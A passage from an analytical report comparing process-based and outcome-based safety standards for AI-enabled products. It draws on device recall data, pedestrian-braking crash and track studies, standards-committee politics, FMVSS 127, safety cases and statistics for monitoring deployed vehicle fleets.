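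A second team has since analysed much the same devices with a different method. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

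In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, which agrees well with the figures of Lee and colleagues. But the link became much weaker once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Missing information then raised the recall rate by an estimated 39%, with a 95% interval from a 16% reduction to a 3.5-fold increase. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with almost completely overlapping intervals. They still conclude that missing evidence is associated with more recalls, but they used a lenient test, counting a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was at least 80%.

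The adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect, because the model controlled for problems that users and makers had reported after the device went on sale. Suppose a maker skips the clinical study, the device gives wrong readings in hospitals, doctors report them, and the maker recalls the device. Holding the reports constant would hide most of the missing study's contribution to the recall. The true effect could therefore be larger than 39%, but 43 recalls are too few to establish how large.

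Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. A scanner can be recalled for an electrical fault even if its learned model works perfectly, and 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Recall counts also depend on how closely makers monitor their devices. Whether a device had a clinical study is a rough measure too. Of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study, only four came with details of its design, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

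Both studies measured safety through recalls among devices that the FDA had authorised as meeting the legal requirements, so neither compared conforming devices with non-conforming ones. On the raw figures, recall rates among these devices differed threefold, a difference that a buyer could have detected from the maker's clinical evidence but not from authorisation alone.

### Pedestrian braking on real roads

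Researchers can directly count the crashes that automatic pedestrian braking is meant to prevent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has done so using police crash reports. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) chose car models on which the system was an optional extra and compared otherwise identical cars with and without it. This removes many differences between vehicles, but buyers who pay for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. Cicchino therefore also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect, since a careful driver should have fewer of both.

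The two methods gave similar results. Cars with the system had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29–30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injury. The study measured safety, not conformity, but it is good evidence that a product relying heavily on learned perception can prevent harm.

The average covered nearly 1,500 crashes. For about 650 of them, the police reports gave enough detail to break the result down, as described in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022):

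| Conditions | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, no street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30–35 mph | 34% lower |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Car turning | No reduction |

Some rows contain so few crashes that a small benefit could have gone undetected. But the rows without a detectable benefit include some of the most dangerous situations. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). Suppose a system prevents a third of crashes wherever there is light and none on unlit roads at night. If such roads at night account for a tenth of all pedestrian crashes but a third of the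 deaths, the system will prevent 30% of crashes but only 22% of deaths. Someone who walks along an unlit 50 mph road every night would get no protection there, despite the average benefit.

The institute's own ratings had the same gap. Until 2022 it tested pedestrian braking only in daylight, and nearly half of the systems it tested for the 2021 model year earned the top rating, "superior". When its engineers ran the same test in the dark on eight small SUVs, performance generally fell enough to lower a superior rating to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic", the lowest of the three ratings, with low beams. The exception was a car that relied on radar alone, which did equally well in the dark but had the worst result in daylight. A superior rating accurately reflected a car's performance on the track but gave buyers little information about how it would perform on unlit roads.

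IIHS responded by adding a night test. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned a superior rating, and more than half got a basic rating or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*. Later systems did better in 25 mph track tests by the motoring organisation AAA, where cars avoided the pedestrian at night 60% of the time in 2025, up from 0% in 2019, according to Carrier Management (2025). The technology may well be significantly reducing night-time crashes, as AASHTO Journal's *AAA* concludes from these results, but a track test can't establish that, and Cicchino's crash data cover cars only up to the 2020 model year.

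Better lighting and brighter clothing ought to help a camera as they help a driver. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested this for IIHS with three 2023 SUVs. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk, under three levels of street lighting. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints, which make a walking person easier for human drivers to recognise. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The table shows how much speed each car lost before impact on an unlit crosswalk with low beams, where 100% means that it stopped in time:

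| Mannequin's clothing | Honda | Mazda | Subaru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black with a reflective jacket | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Honda slowed for black clothing under street lighting, but never for the jacket or the strips, even at the brightest setting. The Mazda also didn't slow for the strips at any light level. So for two of the three cars, clothing designed to make a pedestrian more visible could make the system less likely to brake. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate shapes instead of a person. Three cars are far too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the Subaru's near-perfect record shows that existing technology can avoid it.

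These trials measured braking on a track, not conformity or harm on the road. Mannequins for braking tests have to meet a specification so that cameras and radar register them as people. Developers who know the specification may end up with a system that recognises the mannequin better than it recognises real people, who vary more, so Kidd and Spivey recommend that test writers include more kinds of clothing.

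They did not determine whether real safety clothing, which has its strips on bright fluorescent fabric, would cause the same failures. AAA's 2025 tests included the high-visibility outfits that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to no detection at all in others.

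## What engineers, assessors and standards writers report

People who work with a standard can describe things missing from crash and recall statistics, such as how long a required activity takes and whether anyone learned from it. They are much less reliable judges of whether the product became safer. Suppose a year of extra work halves a pedestrian detector's miss rate, from one in 10,000 encounters to one in 20,000. An engineer who watches 10,000 test encounters with each detector would have a 37% chance of seeing no misses with the old one and a 61% chance with the new one. The engineer could easily conclude that the work had achieved nothing or had been unnecessary.

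### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, the activities an organisation carries out mainly to manage safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance. It may prevent injuries, but it also helps people in the organisation make sense of safety when they can't be certain of it, and it convinces outsiders that the organisation is doing enough. Without safety work, the organisation would lose outsiders' support and couldn't carry on its core business, so safety work can persist even if it prevents no injuries. Because the prevention of injury is hard to measure, evidence that people did the safety work substitutes for evidence that it prevented injuries.

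Rae and Provan write about workplace injuries, but their argument also applies to products. If a carmaker won't buy a pedestrian detector without a safety case, the supplier has to write one whether or not doing so improves the detector. The carmaker can read the safety case in a few days, but checking a miss rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of encounters with pedestrians. A safety case can be sincere safety work and still suffer from the probative blindness that Rae and Alexander described.

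The argument is a model of how organisations behave, so it doesn't show what share of safety work is useless. The American study of OHSAS 18001 found 20% fewer injuries after certification, which is evidence that some safety work prevents harm. The model applies best where results are hard to measure. It applies less well to whether a car brakes for pedestrians at night, because anyone with a test track and a mannequin can check that, and buyers don't have to rely on paperwork.

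### Automotive engineers on neural networks

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, asked Swedish automotive experts about verifying neural networks that interpret a car's surroundings. The project brought together the research institute RISE, two Volvo companies and two engineering firms. It had three parts:

- monthly workshops with experts from industry;
- a review of published research, which started from 14 papers and followed their citations in both directions;
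- a questionnaire for practitioners outside the project, to check the findings of the review.

The workshops confirmed that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). The researchers recommended learning from aerospace, testing complete systems in simulation, and building "safety cages" around the network. Borg and others later built SMIRK, which has a safety cage that rejects camera images unlike the training data.

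This agrees with what Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki found by reading the standard, but the two results aren't fully independent. The researchers presented published work at the workshops, so the experts were partly responding to the same literature. Borg and colleagues are certain that the workshop findings matter to the Swedish car industry, but they describe that part of the research as ad hoc and hard to replicate. They also finished it in 2018, when the first edition of ISO 26262 was still in force and neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 existed. The engineers' complaint helps explain why ISO wrote the newer documents, but it isn't evidence of how well they work.

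Practitioners' reports of specific effects are easier to check than general opinions about a standard. For example, Volkswagen developers said that CARIAD's scheme helped them find gaps in their training data. A colleague could check whether night images were missing from the data, then test whether adding them reduced the miss rate.

### Companies preparing for the AI Act

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that intended to follow the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems. They included startups, larger companies and public bodies, in sectors from healthcare and finance to defence. Among them were the language-model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The main complaints were:

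- **Time.** Organisations would have about six months between the completion of the standards and the legal deadline, but needed at least 12.
- **Cost.** Following the standards would mean significant expense every year, which weighs most on startups and could keep them out of the market.
- **Access.** Participation and influence in the standards committees were unbalanced. Small firms make up 99% of EU companies but often lack the resources to take part.
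- **Overlap.** Some products would come under both the AI Act's standards and those of their own sector.

Even the six months proved optimistic. When the paper appeared in March 2025, the rules for systems such as recruitment software were due to apply from August 2026. Under that timetable, which the EU has since changed, the rules would have applied two months before the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect.

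The interviewers had their own interests. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works for CertifAI, and Jäck works on policy at the General Catalyst Institute. The paper recommends later deadlines and financial support, which the association's members would presumably welcome. None of this makes the answers false, and companies are the best source on their own costs, but companies that expect policymakers to read the results also have a reason to stress the burden. A sample of 23 organisations also can't show how common a problem is across Europe.

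The interviews concern the difficulty of complying, so they provide little evidence on whether compliance makes products safer. Lack of time could plausibly widen the gap between compliance and safety. A fall-detector company with six months to do a year's work might first write the documents an assessor will request, and put off recording more falls by elderly people. A later deadline would give it time for both, but also let a poor detector stay on sale longer without having to meet the requirements.

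### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI Act standards, doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of them for *Bias baked in* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that 54 of these represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. At least 13 came from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%.

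In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission conceded that industry was still in the majority, but called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It also noted that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the campaigners had identified fewer than three quarters of them.

A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't give a response rate, and the full results are on a platform that outsiders can't access.

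Both majorities could be real. Much depends on where the consultants go, as the campaigners' own figures show:

| Grouping of the 143 identified members | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and consultancies | 78 | 55% |
| Companies only | 54 | 38% |
| Everyone except companies | 89 | 62% |

If the consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, industry would lose its majority even with the same members. Whether that description is fair depends on their clients, whom the public can't identify.

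Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. The experts draft the text, but the national standards bodies vote on it. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. The EU gives these three and the environmental coalition ECOS a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on standards of all kinds. The Commission's own evaluation found that such organisations still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. A startup may also feel excluded even though an association represents small firms in general.

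### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. The complaint relied partly on a 2024 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones at issue.

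The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the ruling doesn't extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

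The point about expertise is a good argument against excluding companies, because someone who has never built a fall detector may write a test that every detector passes or none can pass. But it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because an engineer from Microsoft could still help draft a clause if the public knew who employed them. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

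CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and the national members' vote. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. People can comment at the enquiry without belonging to a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This gives them a real chance to object to a weak clause, but it comes late, and they can't see who proposed the clause or what alternatives the committee rejected.

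In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho accepted much of the Commission's account and wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee. She also noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure extends to minutes and lists of participants.

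The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration by the European Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Because she had found no maladministration, the request for more transparency that her office announced two days later was a set of suggestions to the Commission.

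In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). The aims include faster standardisation work and more representation for smaller companies, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026).

### Has industry influence weakened the standards?

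Campaigners think companies have weakened the standards. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), its researcher Bram Vranken accuses large technology companies of "prioritising lightweight and difficult-to-enforce rules". Researchers quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* make the more modest claim that the process is open to industry influence. The membership figures support only the modest claim, since they show that companies had the opportunity to weaken the standards but not that any company used it.

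The drafts leave providers a lot of freedom, for example to choose their own level of acceptable risk. Industry influence could explain this, but so could the difficulty of writing one threshold for every sector. A committee of only consumer groups would have faced the same difficulty.

Companies also want different things from standards. A large company can afford a compliance department and may not mind an expensive standard that keeps smaller rivals out. That would fit the complaints about cost that Kilian and colleagues heard. Vranken, however, complains that the rules are too light. Both complaints could be true of the same standard if it requires extensive documentation but sets no limit on how many falls a detector may miss.

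The best direct evidence about the quality of the drafts comes from the European Commission, where about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against a checklist in February 2025. Under the checklist, among other things, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. The officials found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission didn't attribute these problems to industry, and the drafts have changed since.

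The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because in that standard risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people. Its willingness to reject a standard makes it harder for a company to get a weak one approved, at least if the weakness conflicts with the wording of the law. It would be harder for the Commission to reject a standard for letting providers choose their own miss rates, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

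Researchers could test the campaigners' claim with the 1,288 comments on the draft of EN 18286 if CEN and CENELEC published them with each commenter's affiliation. They could first judge, without seeing the affiliations, whether each comment would make the standard stricter or looser. They could then compare how often the committee accepted loosening comments from companies with how often it accepted tightening comments from everyone else.

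## Proposals for outcome-based standards and their problems

Engineers were already complaining in the 1990s that software standards judged the development process instead of the product. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, came across more than 250 such standards and found no evidence that any of those they reviewed was effective. The wording of the standards generally made it impossible to tell whether they worked. Fenton and Neil contrasted software standards with traditional engineering standards, which specify properties the product must have.

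Proposals to judge results go by several names. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, list "goal based", "performance based", "argument based" and "assurance case" as terms for one category of standard. But people use these terms for at least three different proposals. For a pedestrian detector, they would work like this:

- A performance test has a pass mark. The car must stop before it hits a mannequin on a test track.
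- A safety case has to convince an assessor. The maker chooses its own evidence and argues that the detector is safe enough.
- A limit on harm applies after sale. Cars with the detector must not injure pedestrians more often than a set rate.

### Braking tests with a pass mark

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, sets braking tests for new cars and light trucks in the United States. It doesn't regulate how developers build the system. These are the main requirements in the current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*:

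| | Approaching another vehicle | Approaching a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which the system must work | 10–145 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Highest test speed | 80 km/h, or 100 km/h with some manual braking | 65 km/h |
| Lighting in the tests | Daylight | Daylight and darkness |
| Pass mark | No contact | No contact |

For the dark tests, the track can be no brighter than 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. The car must pass with low beams and, separately, with high beams. These tests address the gap that IIHS found in crash data, where pedestrian braking made no difference at night on unlit roads. According to NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

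A rule that only required cars to have automatic braking would achieve little now. Carmakers have already fitted it to nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds under a voluntary commitment, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But that commitment covers only low speeds, and NHTSA says the vast majority of deaths happen above 40 km/h. The agency expects the new tests to save at least 362 lives a year.

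Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. In its November 2024 reply, NHTSA (2024) estimated that this would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and one more death among pedestrians each year. The estimate is rough, but a pass mark makes it possible to produce one, whereas nobody could calculate how many people would be hurt if a standard required one design review instead of two.

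Carmakers also wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five of seven runs. A car that hits the mannequin in 30% of runs would pass under that rule 65% of the time, but it would complete seven runs without contact only 8% of the time. NHTSA refused. Its older brake standard allows repeated runs because human test drivers vary in how well they brake, but in the new tests the car brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal.

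Even the stricter rule is a poor measure of how often a car fails. By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ bound, seven runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the car hits the mannequin in fewer than about 35% of such runs. The test is much better at identifying cars that can't stop for a pedestrian in the dark than at estimating how often a good car will fail to stop.

A car that brakes for everything would do well on a test that penalised only contact, so FMVSS 127 also has two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. Carmakers argued that avoiding all contact requires earlier and more sensitive braking, which would cause more false alarms and rear-end crashes. NHTSA called this speculative because the carmakers had no data on the size of the increase, but NHTSA had none either and assumed that false braking would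 stay as common as it is now. Its better argument was that the estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs, which leaves a wide margin for error. NHTSA can also order a recall if a car model brakes dangerously for no reason, although the recall would come after drivers had experienced the problem.

### A deadline that may move

Most carmakers must comply with FMVSS 127, the automatic emergency braking standard, from 1 September 2029. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed a delay to 1 September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, though the headline of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the extension sound settled. A court challenge by the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, was on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road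 Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

NHTSA explains that the technology hasn't progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models didn't consistently avoid contact at high speeds or in low light. The Alliance had made a similar argument in 2024, noting that no car in NHTSA's research had avoided the pedestrian on every run at 65 km/h in the dark. NHTSA replied that one fairly cheap car had avoided contact in most tests even though it hadn't been designed for them. The new results partly support the Alliance's doubts about the date, but they show that the tests would force carmakers to improve their products.

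Safety campaigners oppose the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which finds the delay "particularly confounding" while the government is speeding up the deployment of self-driving cars that rely on automatic braking. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, two model years without the requirement could lead to about 720 more deaths over the cars' lifetimes. The true figure would be lower, because some of those cars will meet the standard anyway.

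A process requirement would probably have avoided this problem, because all carmakers could have documented a test plan by 2029, whether or not their cars stopped for pedestrians in the dark.

### Cars that recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests for years. In the laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel barely moves. Volkswagen's software detected tests from signs like these and switched on the full emission controls. It reduced the controls on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving, and US regulators accused the company of cheating in September 2015. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

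The limit was sensible, and the cars met it in the laboratory, but regulators wrongly assumed that the cars would behave the same way elsewhere. The EU has since added a test on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

Volkswagen broke the law, but a developer could get a similar result without intending to cheat, by training a pedestrian detector on 50,000 images of test mannequins. The detector might then miss one mannequin in 1,000 but one real person in 50. It would have no code to recognise a test, and everyone involved might believe that the extra images had made it better at recognising people.

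FMVSS 127 partly protects against this. NHTSA can choose any speed within the listed ranges, any phase of the moon and any layout of up to two lane markings, so a car tuned to a single test speed would probably fail. The system must also work above the highest test speeds, although no test checks how well. But testing takes place on dry, straight tracks in clear air, and the mannequins don't vary much. NHTSA accepts that a standard can't efficiently test all the variation on real roads.

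Secret tests would be harder to prepare for, but US law requires vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", and a carmaker can't certify its cars against a test it has never seen. A rating organisation has more freedom and could keep some of its mannequins' clothing secret until test day. It could then compare its ratings with police crash reports, as IIHS has done for its ratings of other features. The comparison would reveal any high scores that didn't correspond to fewer injuries.

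### From claim to evidence in a safety case

Performance tests suit a narrow task such as emergency braking. A driverless taxi must handle flooded roads, police officers directing traffic and people trapped under the car, and nobody can write a track test for every situation. Safety cases instead make the company responsible for identifying the dangers and arguing that it has dealt with them. Fenton and Neil trace the use of safety cases on North Sea oil platforms to the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, an explosion and fire that killed 167 people.

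UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to self-driving cars and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment but doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a minimum number of test miles. It lists many topics that the safety case should cover, which could remind a team that it had forgotten wheelchair users. The company must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken while the product is in use that would show if part of the safety case was wrong.

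AMLAS, a method from the University of York, deals specifically with learned components. Borg and colleagues used it for SMIRK. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's job and the safety requirements that the wider system places on it.
2. Translate these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. Specify data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and justify the specification.
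4. Train the model, recording the choices made and the results of internal tests.
5. Verify the model independently against its requirements.
6. Install it in the complete system, test it there and record its errors.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If the model fails verification, the developers go back to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more night images.

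*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS for models that learn by trial and error. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination with a probability of at least 60%. AMLAS assumes that the requirements from the wider system are correct, and the evidence for them must come from elsewhere in the safety case. A developer could therefore follow all six stages of AMLAS well and show that the model meets a requirement that is far too weak.

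Here is a short, invented safety argument for a pedestrian detector, with questions that an assessor might use to attack it:

| Part of the argument | What the developer states | How an assessor attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The risk of hitting pedestrians on lit town roads at night is acceptable. | Who decided what is acceptable? What stops drivers from using the system on unlit roads? |
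| Requirement | The detector misses at most one person in 10,000. | How many injuries would that cause, and how does the developer know? |
| Claim about the data | The test encounters represent these roads. | How many involved rain, wheelchairs or dark clothing? |
| Evidence | It missed nobody in 30,000 encounters. | Did the developers exclude any results? Is this the version they will sell? |

Suppose the assessor asks for the raw test records and finds 30,012 encounters, including 12 that the developers removed because they thought the labels were wrong. If all 12 were real misses, the measured miss rate would be about one in 2,500, four times the limit. If only one were a real miss, the 95% upper bound would still rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 6,300, which is above the limit. The developers would have to show that all 12 labels were wrong, run more tests or weaken the claim.

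This attack worked because the argument contained a number and the assessor could see the raw data. The questions about acceptable risk are harder to settle because the developer can choose a lenient figure and defend it at length, as with the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448.

### Safety cases written to confirm

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. A few years earlier, BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". More than 40% of the hazards remained open and more than 30% unclassified, yet the people responsible treated the work as complete. Haddon-Cave traced this to a widespread assumption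 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases, by requiring people to argue that a system is safe, encourage them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She therefore recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches.

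The Nimrod case only partly supports Leveson's argument. A safety case with so many open hazards was poor by any standard, and a careful reader could have rejected it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that people would concentrate on the danger. But the assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway is the kind of bias that Leveson describes. A company that has spent three years and a lot of money on a detector has an even stronger reason to believe in it.

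Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 responds to this problem by requiring developers to record "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute them or accept them openly as remaining risks. In the invented argument above, "the 12 excluded encounters were real misses" would be a defeater. Recording defeaters is useful, but developers still choose most of them and may choose ones they can easily answer.

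In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) accept that handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice remains a problem for Assurance 2.0. They also note that developers sometimes write the argument after making the decisions it documents. They propose spreadsheet templates that break the argument down by phase of development and by factors such as people, machines and methods. The templates may help a team notice a missing topic. But they also make it easier to produce a safety case that looks complete, so the assessor would still need to look for defeaters that the team didn't record.

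### A careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles intended to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government must also monitor how the vehicles perform against these principles. In 2025 it said it planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

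This benchmark is stricter than one based on the average driver. Suppose that human drivers as a whole cause one serious event per million km, and that drunk, speeding and distracted drivers cover 10% of the distance but cause 40% of the events. The other drivers then cause about 0.67 events per million km. A self-driving car with a rate of 0.8 would be safer than the average driver but would not meet the Act's benchmark.

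Comparing self-driving cars only with careful and competent drivers sensibly excludes drunk drivers, but it makes the benchmark hard to measure. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many kilometres careful and competent people drive, which is needed to calculate their crash rate. Until the government sets a figure for that rate, a company and a regulator could look at the same crash record and disagree about whether the cars meet the benchmark.

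The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum also adopted rules for self-driving vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules combine a safety case with monitoring in service. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale, and it covers cars, buses and trucks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate global technical regulation is one that countries such as the United States can use as a basis for their own rules. Countries have six months after formal notification to object to a new UN regulation, so No. 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026.

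Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the central part of the draft technical regulation. Authorities could question a company's simulations and demand further tests. After deployment, manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and the vehicles must carry data recorders, according to S&P Global.

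The UN rules require companies to report harm, but "no unreasonable risk" is not a numerical limit on it. At a March meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said that the drafts relied more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the working group already lists in-service reporting and the safety case requirements as things to improve. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

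### How quickly monitoring can detect a problem

Suppose a regulator did set a limit of one serious event per million km, and a fleet drives 10 million km a quarter. At the limit, the regulator should expect 10 events a quarter. If the cars are twice as dangerous as allowed, it should expect 20. The actual number will vary by chance, so the regulator needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If events occur independently and $\lambda$ is the expected number, the chance of seeing 15 or more is

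$$P(X \ge 15) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{14} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

This probability is about 8% for $\lambda = 10$ and 90% for $\lambda = 20$. With an alarm threshold of 15 events, a fleet exactly at the limit would therefore trigger a false alarm in about 8% of quarters, and a fleet with twice the permitted risk would go undetected in about 10%. A fleet at the limit would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the regulator could respond to an alarm by investigating instead of immediately banning the cars.

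Monitoring works much less well for a small fleet or a rarer harm. The last row below assumes a limit of one death per 100 million km:

| Fleet and harm | Expected per quarter at the limit | Expected at double the limit | Alarm at | False alarm | Doubling missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km, serious events | 10 | 20 | 15 | 8% | 10% |
| 1 million km, serious events | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8% | 68% |
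| 10 million km, deaths | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 82% |

The small fleet would need two and a half years to drive as far as the large one does in a quarter. Even the large fleet would need 25 years before the regulator could expect 10 deaths at the maximum allowed rate. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, and the count would combine deaths from good and bad versions. A small fleet can still reveal a severe failure. If its cars became ten times as dangerous as allowed, an alarm set at three events would go off more than 99% of the time.

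A company can also lower its rate without making its cars safer. Suppose its taxis have 15 serious events in 10 million km of city driving, which is over the limit. It then adds 10 million km on quiet motorways, where they have two more. The combined rate is 17 events in 20 million km, or 0.85 per million, so the fleet meets the limit, although people in the city face the same danger as before. A regulator could prevent this by setting separate limits for different types of road, but each rate would then be calculated from fewer kilometres and fewer events.

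### Counting harm after it happens

The most serious objection to limits on harm is that harm can be counted only after people have been hurt. If the risk doubled in the example with the large fleet, the 15th event would occur after about ten weeks on average, and all 15 events could involve serious injuries.

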